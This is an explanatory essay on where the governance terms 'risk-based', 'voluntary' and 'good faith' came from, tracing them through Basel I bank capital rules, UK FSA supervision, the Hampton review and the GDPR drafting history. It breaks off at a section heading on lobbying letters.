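# How "risk-based," "voluntary" and "good faith" entered AI governance language

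## What do these words mean, and how can their origins be traced?

AI governance is the set of rules, promises and institutions through which governments, companies and standards bodies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it takes the form of documents, including statutes (such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024), executive orders (in which a US president directs federal agencies), technical standards and codes of conduct. Companies also make public commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines the ones that leading AI firms gave the White House in 2023. The terms "risk-based," "voluntary" and "good faith" recur in these documents. Financial regulators, privacy lawyers and cybersecurity officials were using them well before anyone drafted an AI law.

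Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that a regulatory tool brings "policy baggage," meaning practices and problems from the fields where it developed. Similarly, a term that drafters took from bank supervision or computer security may carry assumptions about who decides what is dangerous and who is responsible for mistakes.

A company covered by a statute must obey it or face a penalty. Soft law consists of principles, codes and standards that guide conduct but that no court or agency can enforce in themselves. Nearly all international AI governance is soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists one binding instrument and classes the rest as soft law, including the African Union's continental strategy and the G7 countries' code of conduct, which has eleven commitments for developers of advanced models. Soft law is also quicker to make than a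 statute. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) gives the example of Canada, where the government's proposed AI statute stalled and officials seem to have settled on a voluntary code and other non-statutory tools.

The line between voluntary and binding rules is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classifies documents by formal legal status, not practical effect, and excludes voluntary codes unless following them creates a presumption of conformity with a law already in force. Under such a presumption, regulators treat a company that follows the code as obeying the law until someone shows otherwise. Even without one, a code can cover a legal duty that binds companies whether or not they adopt the code. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) quotes the European Commission describing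 its code on labelling AI-generated content as voluntary and the transparency requirements of the AI Act as legal obligations.

### The three terms in current documents

A risk-based approach is any scheme in which duties, or the regulator's attention, increase with the assessed risk. The AI Act adopts the phrase in Recital 26, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purposes: "a clearly defined risk-based approach should be followed" (reproduced in the European Commission's online guide to the Act). Under this approach, the Act bans some practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems and imposes transparency duties for certain others. EU legislators relied on the phrase again when they amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a "safety component" on the ground that the old one risked classing more systems as high-risk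 than the risk-based approach justified. The term's meaning is still unsettled. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) compares European meat inspection with Australian financial supervision and finds no single agreed set of practices behind the label, which has at least three distinct senses.

A standard, framework or commitment is "voluntary" if no law requires anyone to adopt it, even if there are pressures or rewards for doing so. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) directs agencies to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers." Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory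 licensing.

Good faith means honesty of belief or purpose, and some laws also require that the conduct was reasonable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates developers of the most powerful AI models and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It excepts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances," so an honest but careless developer would not qualify. An employee who wants to report a danger anonymously inside the company needs only a good-faith belief under SB 53 that the danger exists.

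### The parts of a safety obligation

A safety obligation is a duty to prevent, assess, disclose or report harm from an AI system. Breaking an obligation into parts helps show how a word changes it. In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, divided every regulatory instrument into a regulator, a target, a command and a set of consequences. He also pointed out that what triggers a rule can be smaller or larger than the party that must obey it. When a rule limits emissions from any one smokestack, for example, the smokestack triggers the rule but the factory must obey it.

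For AI, what triggers a duty should be treated separately from who owes it, because a company may owe a duty for one model and none for another. That gives five parts: who owes the duty, what triggers it, what standard applies, who judges whether the standard was met, and what follows a breach. On Coglianese's account, the standard may prescribe means (install ventilation) or ends (keep contaminants below a level), require disclosure, or require only that the company plan and write its own internal rules, which leaves it the most freedom. The judge can be a government agency, a trade association, a standards body, or a company that polices its own staff.

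Suppose a state requires any company that releases an AI model to first test whether the model can help people carry out cyberattacks, and to publish an accurate summary of the results. A state agency checks the summaries and fines companies that get them wrong. Adding "risk-based," "voluntary" or "good faith" would each change a different part of this rule.

| Part of the obligation | The invented duty | With one word added |
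|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Any company that releases an AI model | "Voluntary": only companies that sign up |
| What triggers it | The release of any model | "Risk-based": the release of a model that the agency rates high-risk |
| What standard applies | Test for help with cyberattacks and publish an accurate summary | No change |
| Who judges | A state agency | No change |
| What follows a breach | A fine | "Good faith": no fine for an honest error |

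Real drafting is more complicated than the table. Under a risk-based rule, someone has to rate the risk, and whoever sets the threshold decides how many companies have any duty. A legislature could also use risk to vary how thorough the test must be, or how often the agency inspects. If a company signs up to the voluntary version, the other four parts of the rule may apply to it, or there may be no one to judge its compliance and no consequence for failing. Under the good-faith version, the agency must find out what the company believed when it published, and the company holds most of the evidence. SB 53's exception applies one step earlier than the one in the table, because a statement that is both honest and reasonable is not prohibited, so there is no breach to punish.

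### Legal transplants and the tests of borrowing

A legal transplant is a rule or regulatory tool taken from one jurisdiction or field of law and used in another. Comparative lawyers developed the idea to describe borrowing between countries. *Natural Transplants* (Casado Pérez and Lifshitz, 2022) applies it to resource management, where decision-makers facing a new problem, such as air rights for drones or the sharing of scarce vaccines, often use a mechanism they already know instead of tailoring one to the case. Lawyers can also borrow less than a whole rule. *Constitutional Borrowing* (Tebbe and Tsai) includes arguments, concepts and even figures of speech among the things they carry from one domain to another to persuade. "Risk-based" could have entered AI governance as a working method or merely as an attractive label.

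The concept is loose. Kalantry (2020), writing about statutes on sex-selective abortion, criticized the lack of rigor around it and tried to draw some boundaries. It is even easier to overclaim about single terms, so it makes sense to ask for four kinds of evidence: explicit citation, copied wording, the same people or organizations in both fields, and timing.

Explicit citation is the best evidence for tracing a term's origin. In SB 53's findings, for example, California's legislators name the governor's report on frontier AI policy, so we know they were aware of it. But a citation to a whole report doesn't show where any particular phrase in the law came from.

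Researchers now use software to look for copied wording. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the exact sequences of five, eight and ten words shared by pairs of state guidance documents on AI in schools, and uses a language model to catch close paraphrases. Its example of copying involves a template from the organization TeachAI and the guidance of West Virginia and Utah. These counts show that two texts overlap, but not which came first or whether both drew on a third. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) uses 4,721 hand-labeled pairs of legislative passages to train software to recognize five classes of relation between texts. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a study by Tuan Pham and colleagues of how language passes from bill to bill across 1,804 pieces of US legislation on AI and automated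 decisions.

The direction of copying is easier to establish when the search starts with a model bill, a text that an organization writes for legislators to adopt. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) outlines a procedure in which the researcher identifies the model bill, collects a large body of legislation and searches it for reused text. If the model bill has a known author and date, it is a candidate for the source. This method works poorly for a single term. "Good faith" has two words and "voluntary" has one, below the five-word minimum in the schools study. Copied wording can support a claim about these terms only if the surrounding sentence was copied too.

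If the same people or organizations worked on two documents, a term could have passed from one to the other through them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, produced a cybersecurity framework and later an AI risk management framework, which Kaminski traces to the cybersecurity one. Such a connection is a better lead than similar wording in documents from unconnected sources, though it does not establish where a given word came from.

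Dates are more useful for ruling out borrowing than for proving it. A drafter cannot have borrowed from a text that did not yet exist, but close dates prove little. In 2023 the White House, the Canadian government and the G7 each issued or secured voluntary commitments for AI developers, and the shared year is as consistent with separate responses to the same events as with imitation. Dates and the people involved can make borrowing more likely, but proving it takes citation or long runs of copied text, and a clear direction.

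A shared word alone is very weak evidence of borrowing. "Voluntary" is ordinary English, and "good faith" is common throughout the law. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a US federal statute, requires lobbying firms to give a "good faith estimate" of their income from each client, but it would be unreasonable to conclude from this that California's legislators took the phrase from that law.

One name can also cover different tools. Kaminski's example is the impact assessment, which AI laws use widely. One version comes from environmental law and is meant to start a public debate before a project begins. Another is a diluted form of licensing, in which a company analyzes its own risks and answers to a central regulator. A third is a private management technique whose results may never leave the company. Counting the phrase "impact assessment" in AI laws would not separate these versions.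 An idea can also appear without its usual name. SB 53's findings express risk-based thinking when they refer to developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks."

### Drafts, dockets and lobbying filings

A drafting history consists of the successive versions of a text, with the notes, amendments and committee analyses that record why it changed. It is especially useful for dating changes in wording. The June 2026 executive order followed a May draft that the president did not sign. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the May version allowed the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The figure in the signed order is 30 days. That looks like a compromise, but we can't tell from the two texts who agreed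 to it or why. The comparison is even less informative about the word "voluntary". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the framework was voluntary in both versions, so whoever chose the term had done so by May.

Committee analyses sometimes give a reason for a change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns," including the exception for good-faith, reasonable statements. The analysis also names two organizations that opposed the bill and three that would oppose it unless it was amended, but it does not link any of the changes to a particular organization. On this evidence, the exception was a concession to the bill's opponents, but it is unknown which of them wanted it or whether any of them proposed the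 wording.

A comment docket, the public file of submissions that an agency or legislature receives on a proposal, preserves requests in the words of the people who made them, with names attached. But it doesn't prove that officials heeded a particular request. When EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, they softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to take measures supporting that understanding. In explaining the change, they cited "experience shared by stakeholders" but named none of them. A researcher could find a company's request for exactly this change in the consultation file and still not know whether it made a difference, because others may have wanted the same thing or officials may have planned it already.

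US lobbying disclosures contain even less detail. Federal law requires regular reports that name the client, the subjects and often the bill numbers, the chambers or agencies that lobbyists contacted, and a rounded sum of money. A filing can prove that a company paid to influence a bill, but it rarely includes the wording the company wanted and need not state whether the company supported or opposed the bill. The forms tend to lack details like the 14-day limit that BGR mentions. Position papers and letters are more useful because they contain the sender's preferred language. If a phrase in a letter is absent from the previous draft and appears in the next one, that is good evidence of influence. Such letters reach the public mostly when the sender publishes them or someone obtains them through a records request.

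## Where did "risk-based" regulation come from?

In 1988, the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members were central bankers and supervisors from twelve countries, agreed on a standard that tied the minimum capital of international banks to risk. Capital is roughly the money that shareholders have put into a bank plus the profits it has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Each country had to write the standard, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, usually called Basel I, into its own rules.

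Basel I sorts a bank's assets into categories and gives each category a risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. The bank multiplies each asset by its weight and adds up the results. By the end of 1992 its capital had to equal at least 8% of that total. For a single loan, the sum is:

capital needed = amount of the loan × risk weight × 8%

A loan of 100 to a private company has a weight of 100%, so the bank needs 8 of capital. A home mortgage of 100 has a weight of 50%, so the bank needs 4. The committee chose the lower weight because such mortgages had "a very low record of loss in most countries."

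The committee admitted that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements." For example, all loans to private companies had the same weight, so a loan to a thriving manufacturer and a loan to a struggling one both required capital equal to 8% of the loan, although the struggling one would probably pay more interest. GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals* reports the criticism that Basel I therefore gave banks a reason to prefer riskier loans. Around 2000, many of the more sophisticated participants in the Basel process wanted regulators to accept credit risk models instead of the fixed weights.

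The committee wrote of "risk weights." A year later, US agencies named their own version the *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. American bankers therefore knew the term "risk-based" by 1989, but that doesn't show that later users took it from them.

### Scoring firms and planning inspections

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and investment firms, used "risk-based" to describe how it divided up its own effort. An early example is its supervision of firms' preparations for the Year 2000 problem, the fear that computers would misread dates after 1999. According to CMS Law-Now's *FSA Update* (1999), the FSA planned "a risk-based approach to supervision" of these preparations, using information it had already collected from firms. In January 2000 it published a plan to supervise firms this way in general. In an account of the plan published by the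 Association of Corporate Treasurers (2001), the FSA described removing all failure from the financial system as impossible and undesirable.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) called its scoring system ARROW, short for Advanced, Risk-Responsive Operating FrameWork. Supervisors estimated how much a problem at a firm would damage the FSA's statutory objectives, such as market confidence and consumer protection, and how likely the problem was given the firm's business, customers, controls and management. A presentation by the FSA (2007) expressed a firm's priority as impact times probability. *The FSA's approach to supervision* says that the analysis of probability would be "minimal" for a firm whose failure would have little impact.

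In practice, the FSA often used size as a stand-in for impact. The National Audit Office's *A Review under Section 12 of the Financial Services and Markets Act* (2007) found that a team of eight was responsible for HSBC and that each of the 1,000 largest firms had a dedicated supervisor. Smaller firms dealt with the FSA mostly by letter and through a call centre, while software checked their returns against 24 criteria. The auditors had the FSA compare the hours it spent on each firm with the firm's risk rating, found a fairly strong correlation, and concluded that the FSA seemed to be allocating resources effectively. But the correlation shows only that staff time followed the ratings, which could have been wrong. The FSA's supervisors were less confident than the auditors. Asked whether resources went to the key risks, 46% answered "usually" and 46% "sometimes."

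The British government then spread the method beyond finance. In 2004 the Chancellor asked the businessman Philip Hampton to find ways to make inspection and enforcement less burdensome. In *Reducing administrative burdens*, Hampton (2005) recommended that every regulator base its enforcement program on risk assessment and inspect only with a reason. As examples of wasted effort, he cited Environment Agency inspectors who visited one pet cemetery eight times a year, and local trading standards officers who missed 40% of high-risk premises in 2002–03 while making over 72,000 visits to low-risk ones. After the Environment Agency began using risk assessment for waste sites, its annual inspections of them fell from 125,000 to 84,000. Hampton thought regulators overall could make about a million fewer inspections.

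The government accepted all 35 of Hampton's recommendations, according to Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators*. Hampton had written mostly of "risk assessment," but officials soon used "risk-based" to sum up his message. The National Audit Office's *Regulatory Quality* (2008) said he had urged regulators to become "more risk-based," and the government complained in evidence to Parliament's Select Committee on Regulatory Reform of inspection regimes that "were not risk-based."

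Hampton's remit was limited to the cost of checking whether businesses obeyed the rules. He expressly did not consider whether any business should meet a different standard. Under his scheme, a low-risk business could expect fewer inspections and less paperwork, but it would have to be just as safe or clean as before.

The phrase gained another use in rules against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards meant to stop criminals and terrorists from moving money through the financial system. It issued guidance on the risk-based approach in 2007 and made it the subject of the first of its forty recommendations in 2012. Under that recommendation, countries should require banks and certain other businesses to assess the risks of their own customers and products. A bank must carry out more checks where it finds a higher risk, such as asking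 where a customer's wealth came from, and national law may let it carry out fewer where it finds a lower one. The bank makes the initial assessment, but its supervisor can reject it.

### Three senses of "risk-based"

These schemes use risk to decide different things. Under risk-based supervision, a regulator concentrates its inspections on the firms it considers riskiest, as the FSA did with ARROW. Under risk categories, a law or standard sorts activities or products in advance and attaches duties to each category. Basel I works this way, and the EU AI Act mostly does too. Under risk-based self-assessment, a firm rates its own risks and adjusts its precautions to match, as FATF expects of banks.

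Two hypothetical firms show how much the results can differ. Northbank has five million customers and offers only savings accounts. Quickwire has ten employees and sends cash abroad for a few hundred customers.

| Sense of "risk-based" | Who rates the risk | Result for Northbank | Result for Quickwire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The regulator | A permanent team of inspectors, because its failure would hurt millions of people | An annual form and a telephone helpline |
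| Categories | The legislature | Registration only, because the statute lists savings accounts as low-risk | A license, an annual audit and identity checks on every customer, because the statute lists cash transfers as high-risk |
| Self-assessment | Each firm | Extensive checks, because its managers worry about stolen identities | Basic checks, because its managers think most customers are sending small sums to relatives |

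Northbank is high-risk to the inspectors but low-risk under the statute. If a country used both supervision and categories, Quickwire would have the heavier duties but might go for years without anyone checking whether it performed them. Under self-assessment, if a criminal uses Quickwire, the regulator has to argue that the managers' assessment was unreasonable when they made it, because there is no fixed level of checks that the firm had to meet.

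Risk-based supervision keeps the legal duty the same but changes how closely a supervisor checks compliance. Risk categories determine which duty a firm has, if any. Self-assessment lets a firm define much of the standard it must meet. A politician who promises "risk-based" rules could mean any of these, and a company that welcomes the promise may have a different one in mind.

Researchers noticed this looseness long before there were AI laws. In *CARR Research*, a booklet from the London School of Economics' Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation, Bridget Hutter and Sally Lloyd-Bostock call risk-based regulation a "cluster of tools and characteristics" rather than a coherent method.

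### Kaminski's family tree

Kaminski sorts risk regulation by origin and finds at least four models. The first is quantitative, developed by US agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials must measure a harm before regulating it, and they usually weigh a rule's costs against its benefits. The second is the environmental impact statement, a public document under the National Environmental Policy Act. Critics object that this process requires little beyond disclosure. In the third, which she calls the UK version, a central regulator scores firms or activities and directs enforcement accordingly. The fourth is enterprise risk management, a company's continuing process for finding and reducing the risks it faces. Regulators can encourage it with guidance, safe harbors or the threat of enforcement.

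She then assigns AI texts to these models, often more than one at a time. She calls the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act a "clear descendant" of the UK version, though the draft also borrows from product regulation. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a more distant relative. She traces NIST's AI risk management framework to enterprise risk management. A Washington State bill on automated decisions draws on the environmental model and probably on data protection law. The proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 deliberately combines those two and adds some enterprise risk management.

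The tree helps explain why people talk past each other. Someone who thinks of an impact assessment as a public document will find a confidential one worthless, while a risk manager may fear that publishing it would make staff less candid. The tree is less reliable as a history of who borrowed from whom, and some branches have much better evidence than others.

Hampton is better described as turning an existing UK practice into government policy than as starting it. Kaminski writes that the UK version "began" with the Hampton report, but the FSA was describing its supervision as risk-based six years earlier, and Hampton himself counted 36 national regulators, out of 63, that already used some sort of risk assessment. Kaminski cites the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin on this point, but *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin 2010) says that Hampton "endorsed"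 frameworks that four UK regulators, including the FSA, had developed. Fry dates the approach's popularity in Britain to the 1990s, when politicians worried that over-regulation was holding back industry.

Britain was one of several sources. According to Black and Baldwin, Australia's financial regulator based its system on those of the FSA and the Canadian banking regulator, and Singapore's drew on the Canadian one. France and Colombia adopted the FSA's model. Portugal's environmental regulator combined an Irish framework with a Dutch one. Regulators shared the details in bilateral exchanges and through international networks. There is therefore good evidence that they borrowed methods of supervision, and of who borrowed from whom, but this evidence does not cover the wording of statutes.

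The link to the AI Act is harder to establish. Kaminski calls the draft a clear descendant but cites no drafting document, and her case seems to rest on the fact that the UK scheme and the draft both use labels such as "high risk." The UK scheme uses those labels to decide whom to inspect, while the draft used them to decide who had which duties, a question Hampton had deliberately left aside. In form, the draft looks more like Basel I, which also attaches requirements to categories fixed in advance, but that resemblance is no better as proof of descent. Product regulation is the more plausible source. The environmental branch of Kaminski's account has firmer support, because the Washington bill would require public comment on draft assessments before their approval, a distinctive feature of the impact statement process. The NIST branch has the strongest support, because the AI framework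 and its cybersecurity predecessor share an author.

### What went wrong with risk-based supervision

Black and Baldwin identify five steps common to risk-based frameworks. The regulator sets its objectives, decides how much risk it will tolerate, assesses the risks, scores firms or activities, and allocates its resources according to the scores. Much of their criticism is about using the score to answer questions that scoring can't resolve, though they don't reject the method.

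One such question is where spending reduces risk the most. Black and Baldwin imagine two companies, Millco, which presents 80 units of risk, and Scatterco, which presents 90. Millco has one site and cooperative managers, so spending £5,000 on it would cut its risk to 20. Scatterco is disorganized and has many sites, so the same sum would only cut its risk to 70. A regulator that always chooses the company with the highest score will spend the money on Scatterco and remove 20 units of risk when it could have removed 60. Adding cooperativeness to the score doesn't solve the problem. If uncooperative firms score higher, the regulator spends the most on firms where it achieves little, and if they score lower, firms have a reason to be uncooperative. Black and Baldwin would assess risk and cooperativeness separately and have the regulator choose openly between them.

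The scores also look more objective than they are. Some regulators reviewed old assessments and found that their supervisors had routinely overestimated the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30%. Good data may not exist either. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock found that the database of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, was of very limited use for predicting which groups of doctors were likely to perform badly, because the council had built it for other purposes.

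Rare events pose a deeper difficulty. Workplace slips and trips happen often enough for a regulator to estimate where the next ones will occur, but banking systems collapse too rarely to leave a comparable record. Black and Baldwin call the second case uncertainty rather than risk, and complain that the language of risk hides the difference. Fry applies the point to AI, arguing that nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome for certain AI technologies. If that is right, a law that sorts those technologies into risk categories relies more on political judgment than on measurement. That may still be a reasonable way to write a law, but it weakens the claim that the categories are technical findings.

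Regulators who rely on firms' internal controls have a further problem, because a firm designs those controls to protect its own profits and survival. The FSA met this problem when it required firms to show that they were treating customers fairly. Some offered customer satisfaction surveys as proof, but the FSA objected that people who don't understand a financial product may be happy with one that doesn't suit them.

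The financial crisis of 2007–09 badly damaged the reputation of risk-based supervision, above all in Britain. Black and Baldwin report a widespread perception that it had "signally failed" to protect the public from the collapse of the banking system. The method was partly at fault. The FSA assessed firms one at a time, but losses spread through the connections between them. Securitisation, or bundling loans and selling them to investors, led to dangerous concentrations of risk, although regulators had assumed it spread risk safely around the system. Black and Baldwin call the general danger "model myopia," in which officials become so committed to a set of indicators that they miss whatever the indicators leave out.

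Politics also contributed to the failure. The government praised "light touch" regulation, and the FSA's statute required it to consider Britain's competitive position. The FSA's chairman and the governor of the Bank of England both told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that they would have met political and market hostility if they had made banks rein in their activities before the crash. This makes it hard to say how much the scoring was to blame. With a better model, the FSA might have seen the danger, but it would still have needed political support to act, and it probably didn't have enough.

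The crisis also exposed how awkward it is for a regulator to decide in advance to give some dangers little attention. The FSA had been open about this, and its 2007 presentation had a slide on "non-zero failure." *The emergence of risk-based regulation and the new public management* (Black 2005) had already connected ARROW with the limits of blame. Managers at some agencies had even promoted risk-based regulation on the theory that officials who followed the framework would be safe from criticism. But after a catastrophe, few people accept a low risk score as a good enough reason for having paid little attention.

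Regulators responded by revising the approach. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in October 2009 that the agency had to be "proactive and not reactive" in managing risk, and that this was mainly a matter of judgment. Canada's banking regulator set up a committee of supervisors and senior managers to look for emerging risks and analyze their effect on banks. Financial regulators also began to consider how the wider economy could harm a bank, although Black and Baldwin thought regulators were slower to consider how a bank could harm the wider system. Hampton had proposed a simpler safeguard in 2005, a small number of random inspections to test whether the risk scores were right. Black and Baldwin add that such inspections help only if inspectors look beyond the usual checklist. International standard-setters still accepted the phrase, and FATF put it at the head of its recommendations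 less than three years after the crisis.

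## How did "risk-based" enter European privacy law?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. It imposes duties on "controllers," the organizations that decide why and how to process personal data, and gives rights to "data subjects," the people the data are about. The European Commission proposed it on January 25, 2012, to replace a 1995 directive. It needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate. Governments take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the chair, called the Presidency, redrafts the text between meetings. Footnotes in these drafts record which countries objected to what, so we can trace the phrase "risk-based" more closely here than in most laws.

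The Commission's proposal already tied some duties to risk. A controller had to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a study of how its plans would affect people's privacy, only if the processing presented specific risks. Some other duties, such as keeping documentation, depended on size, with exemptions for certain companies with fewer than 250 employees. The Commission estimated that the whole reform would save companies €2.3 billion in administrative costs. *Data protection package* (2012), a progress report that Cyprus wrote as Presidency of the Council of the European Union, reports that most governments doubted this and expected compliance costs to exceed any savings.

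### The instruction of December 2012

The governments broadly agreed that the size exemption was a poor way to cut those costs, because a company's size has little to do with how well it protects data, and a firm of ten can hold the medical records of millions. Germany pointed out that the same exemption would excuse 99.8% of foreign companies from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU.

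Cyprus asked for alternatives, and many governments replied that risk should be the main criterion. Riskier processing would justify more detailed and prescriptive duties than safer processing would. The progress report breaks risk down into the possible harm to a person, such as discrimination, financial loss or identity theft, and the factors that affect how likely that harm is.

Governments agreed less on who should assess the risk. Some thought controllers were best placed to do this, and that holding them accountable for the outcome would work better than a list of requirements that encouraged box-ticking. Some also argued that individuals had a duty to behave responsibly, for example on social media. Others worried about legal certainty, and the report concluded that a general clause about risk would not remove the need to define each duty separately.

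On December 6 and 7, 2012, the ministers instructed their officials to write a "strengthened risk-based approach" into the draft. The Council of the European Union's press release, *3207th Council meeting* (2012), gives the purpose as reducing administrative burdens and companies' compliance costs. The ministers' starting point was cost, although Cyprus had asked for ways to make these reductions while keeping the necessary level of protection.

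### The duty to "ensure" compliance

Article 22(1) of the Commission's proposal gave controllers a general duty to adopt policies and take appropriate measures "to ensure and be able to demonstrate" that their processing complied with the regulation. Cyprus kept this wording in its draft of December 4, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), but put the paragraph in square brackets to show that it was unsettled. Cyprus agreed with Belgium, Ireland and others that there were dangers in such a vague duty, which applied to every controller and carried penalties.

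Ireland, one of the clause's critics, became responsible for redrafting it after taking over the Presidency in January 2013. Ireland's version appeared on January 28 in the Council of the European Union's *Implementation of risk-based approach in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2013). The table compares that version with the earlier and later ones.

| Version | What the controller must take into account | What the controller must do |
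|---|---|---|
| Commission's wording, 2012 | Nothing specified | Adopt policies and take appropriate measures to "ensure and be able to demonstrate" compliance |
| January 28, 2013 | The nature, scope and purposes of the processing, and the risks for people's "fundamental rights and freedoms" | Take appropriate measures to "[ensure and] be able to demonstrate" compliance |
| May 31, 2013 | As before, plus the context, with "fundamental" deleted | Take appropriate measures "and be able to demonstrate" compliance |
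| October 3, 2014 | As before, plus the likelihood and severity of the risk | As in May 2013 |
| Adopted GDPR, Article 24(1), 2016 | Much the same as in October 2014 | Take appropriate technical and organizational measures "to ensure and to be able to demonstrate" compliance |

The words "taking into account" changed the standard that a controller had to meet. In the Commission's version, only the word "appropriate" allowed for differences between controllers. The Irish version made that allowance explicit. A tennis club with a list of members' addresses, for example, could do much less than a dating app that stores its users' HIV status. Ireland also moved the duty to adopt policies into a separate paragraph and applied it only "where proportionate." Both changes left more to the judgment of the controller, which has to choose its measures before any regulator examines them.

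The brackets around "ensure and" raised a different issue, whether to impose an obligation of result. Someone who owes such an obligation breaches it if the result does not come about, however hard they tried. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel normally owes a result, while a doctor normally owes only competent treatment. In a footnote, the Irish Presidency sided with the governments that questioned "the feasibility of a result obligation."

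Suppose the tennis club's secretary gives the address list to a sponsor, against the club's clear instructions. If the club had to ensure compliance, the unlawful disclosure alone might put it in breach of Article 22(1). If it only had to take measures suited to the risk, the regulator would have to argue that the club's instructions and training were inadequate for a small club with an address list.

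The change had limits. "Appropriate measures to ensure" compliance can be read as a duty to take sensible steps toward compliance. On that reading, the Commission had never required a guaranteed result. Ireland also linked the question to Article 5(f), a separate principle that made the controller responsible for compliance. The draft still contained specific rules, such as the ban on reusing data for an incompatible purpose, and the club could have broken one of those.

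By May 31, 2013, the Council of the European Union (2013) had dropped "ensure" from its text, and the sentence no longer specified what the measures were supposed to achieve. A strict regulator could still have argued that nobody can demonstrate compliance without complying, but the controller would have had a better reply than before. Deleting "fundamental" probably helped individuals, because risks to their other legal rights could then count.

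### Risk as a trigger

Elsewhere in the draft, whether a controller had a particular duty depended on risk. The rule on data breaches changed the most. The January 2013 version required a controller to notify the regulator only if a breach was likely to "adversely affect" people. In May the condition became "severely affect," and in October 2014 it became a "high risk" to their rights and freedoms. Each change let companies report fewer breaches. The adopted GDPR reversed the trend by requiring a controller to notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to result in any risk.

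Governments disagreed about how far to take the risk-based approach. In March 2013, some opposed a duty to consult the regulator before starting high-risk processing because controllers would have to wait for the consultation to end. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), a progress note from that month, also records the idea that a controller following a code of conduct might need no further risk assessment. In May, Ireland made it optional to appoint a data protection officer, an expert who monitors compliance from inside the organization, unless EU or national law required one.

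The governments had agreed that headcount was a poor test, but they also brought back the size exemption. In January, Ireland had removed it from the record-keeping rule and excused low-risk processing instead. By May, the rule again exempted companies with fewer than 250 employees unless their processing involved specific risks.

Council negotiators had trouble defining high risk. By September 2014 Italy, which held the Presidency, had tried "significant likelihood" and then "concrete possibility." The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a note of September 26, proposed "particular risk" instead. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Spain and the UK objected that "particular" did not convey seriousness, but the phrase stayed in the October text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European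 Parliament and of the Council* (2014). That text's definition is nearly circular, and its list of processing that may create risks, including profiling and the use of children's data, is more useful. It also calls for an "objective assessment" of whether the risk is high.

The drafters sometimes named their sources. Ireland credited its exemption for low-risk processing to Article 18(2) of the 1995 directive, and its first threshold for reporting breaches to the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on electronic communications. Italy took the phrase "particular risk" from the same ePrivacy Directive. These citations are good evidence that the drafters borrowed from earlier EU privacy law. Cyprus and Ireland attributed the general idea of a risk-based approach to the governments' own complaints about burdens.

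There is no comparable evidence that the phrase came from finance. The Financial Action Task Force had made the risk-based approach its first recommendation earlier in 2012, so some officials surely knew the phrase from the rules against money laundering, but the timing alone doesn't show that they borrowed it. The distant British origin that Kaminski suggests is also doubtful, because the Council was changing what controllers had to do, not whom regulators inspected. The UK wanted to delete Article 22, complaining that it overlapped with other duties and focused on procedures instead of outcomes.

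### From partial agreement to the final articles

In October 2014 the Council reached a "partial general approach" on the chapter about controllers. The European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2014) lists the conditions attached to it, including that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. The Council still had to negotiate with Parliament, and the word "ensure" was back in the text by the time the two institutions adopted the GDPR in 2016.

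In the final law, Articles 24, 25 and 32 apply to every controller, and risk affects only how much each must do. Article 24 contains the general duty described above. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, taking account of risk, cost and the available technology. Article 32 requires a level of security appropriate to the risk. Under Article 35, risk determines whether the duty applies at all, and a controller must carry out an impact assessment only if its processing is likely to result in a high risk. The controller makes the first judgment, but the article lists some kinds of processing that always require an assessment, and regulators must publish lists of others.

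The return of "ensure" did not create an absolute guarantee, at least for security. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, that a breach does not by itself prove that the controller's measures were inadequate. But it also ruled that the controller must prove its security was appropriate and that national courts must examine the measures themselves, so a company cannot win merely by showing that it assessed the risk and reached a conclusion.

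### The lobbying letters

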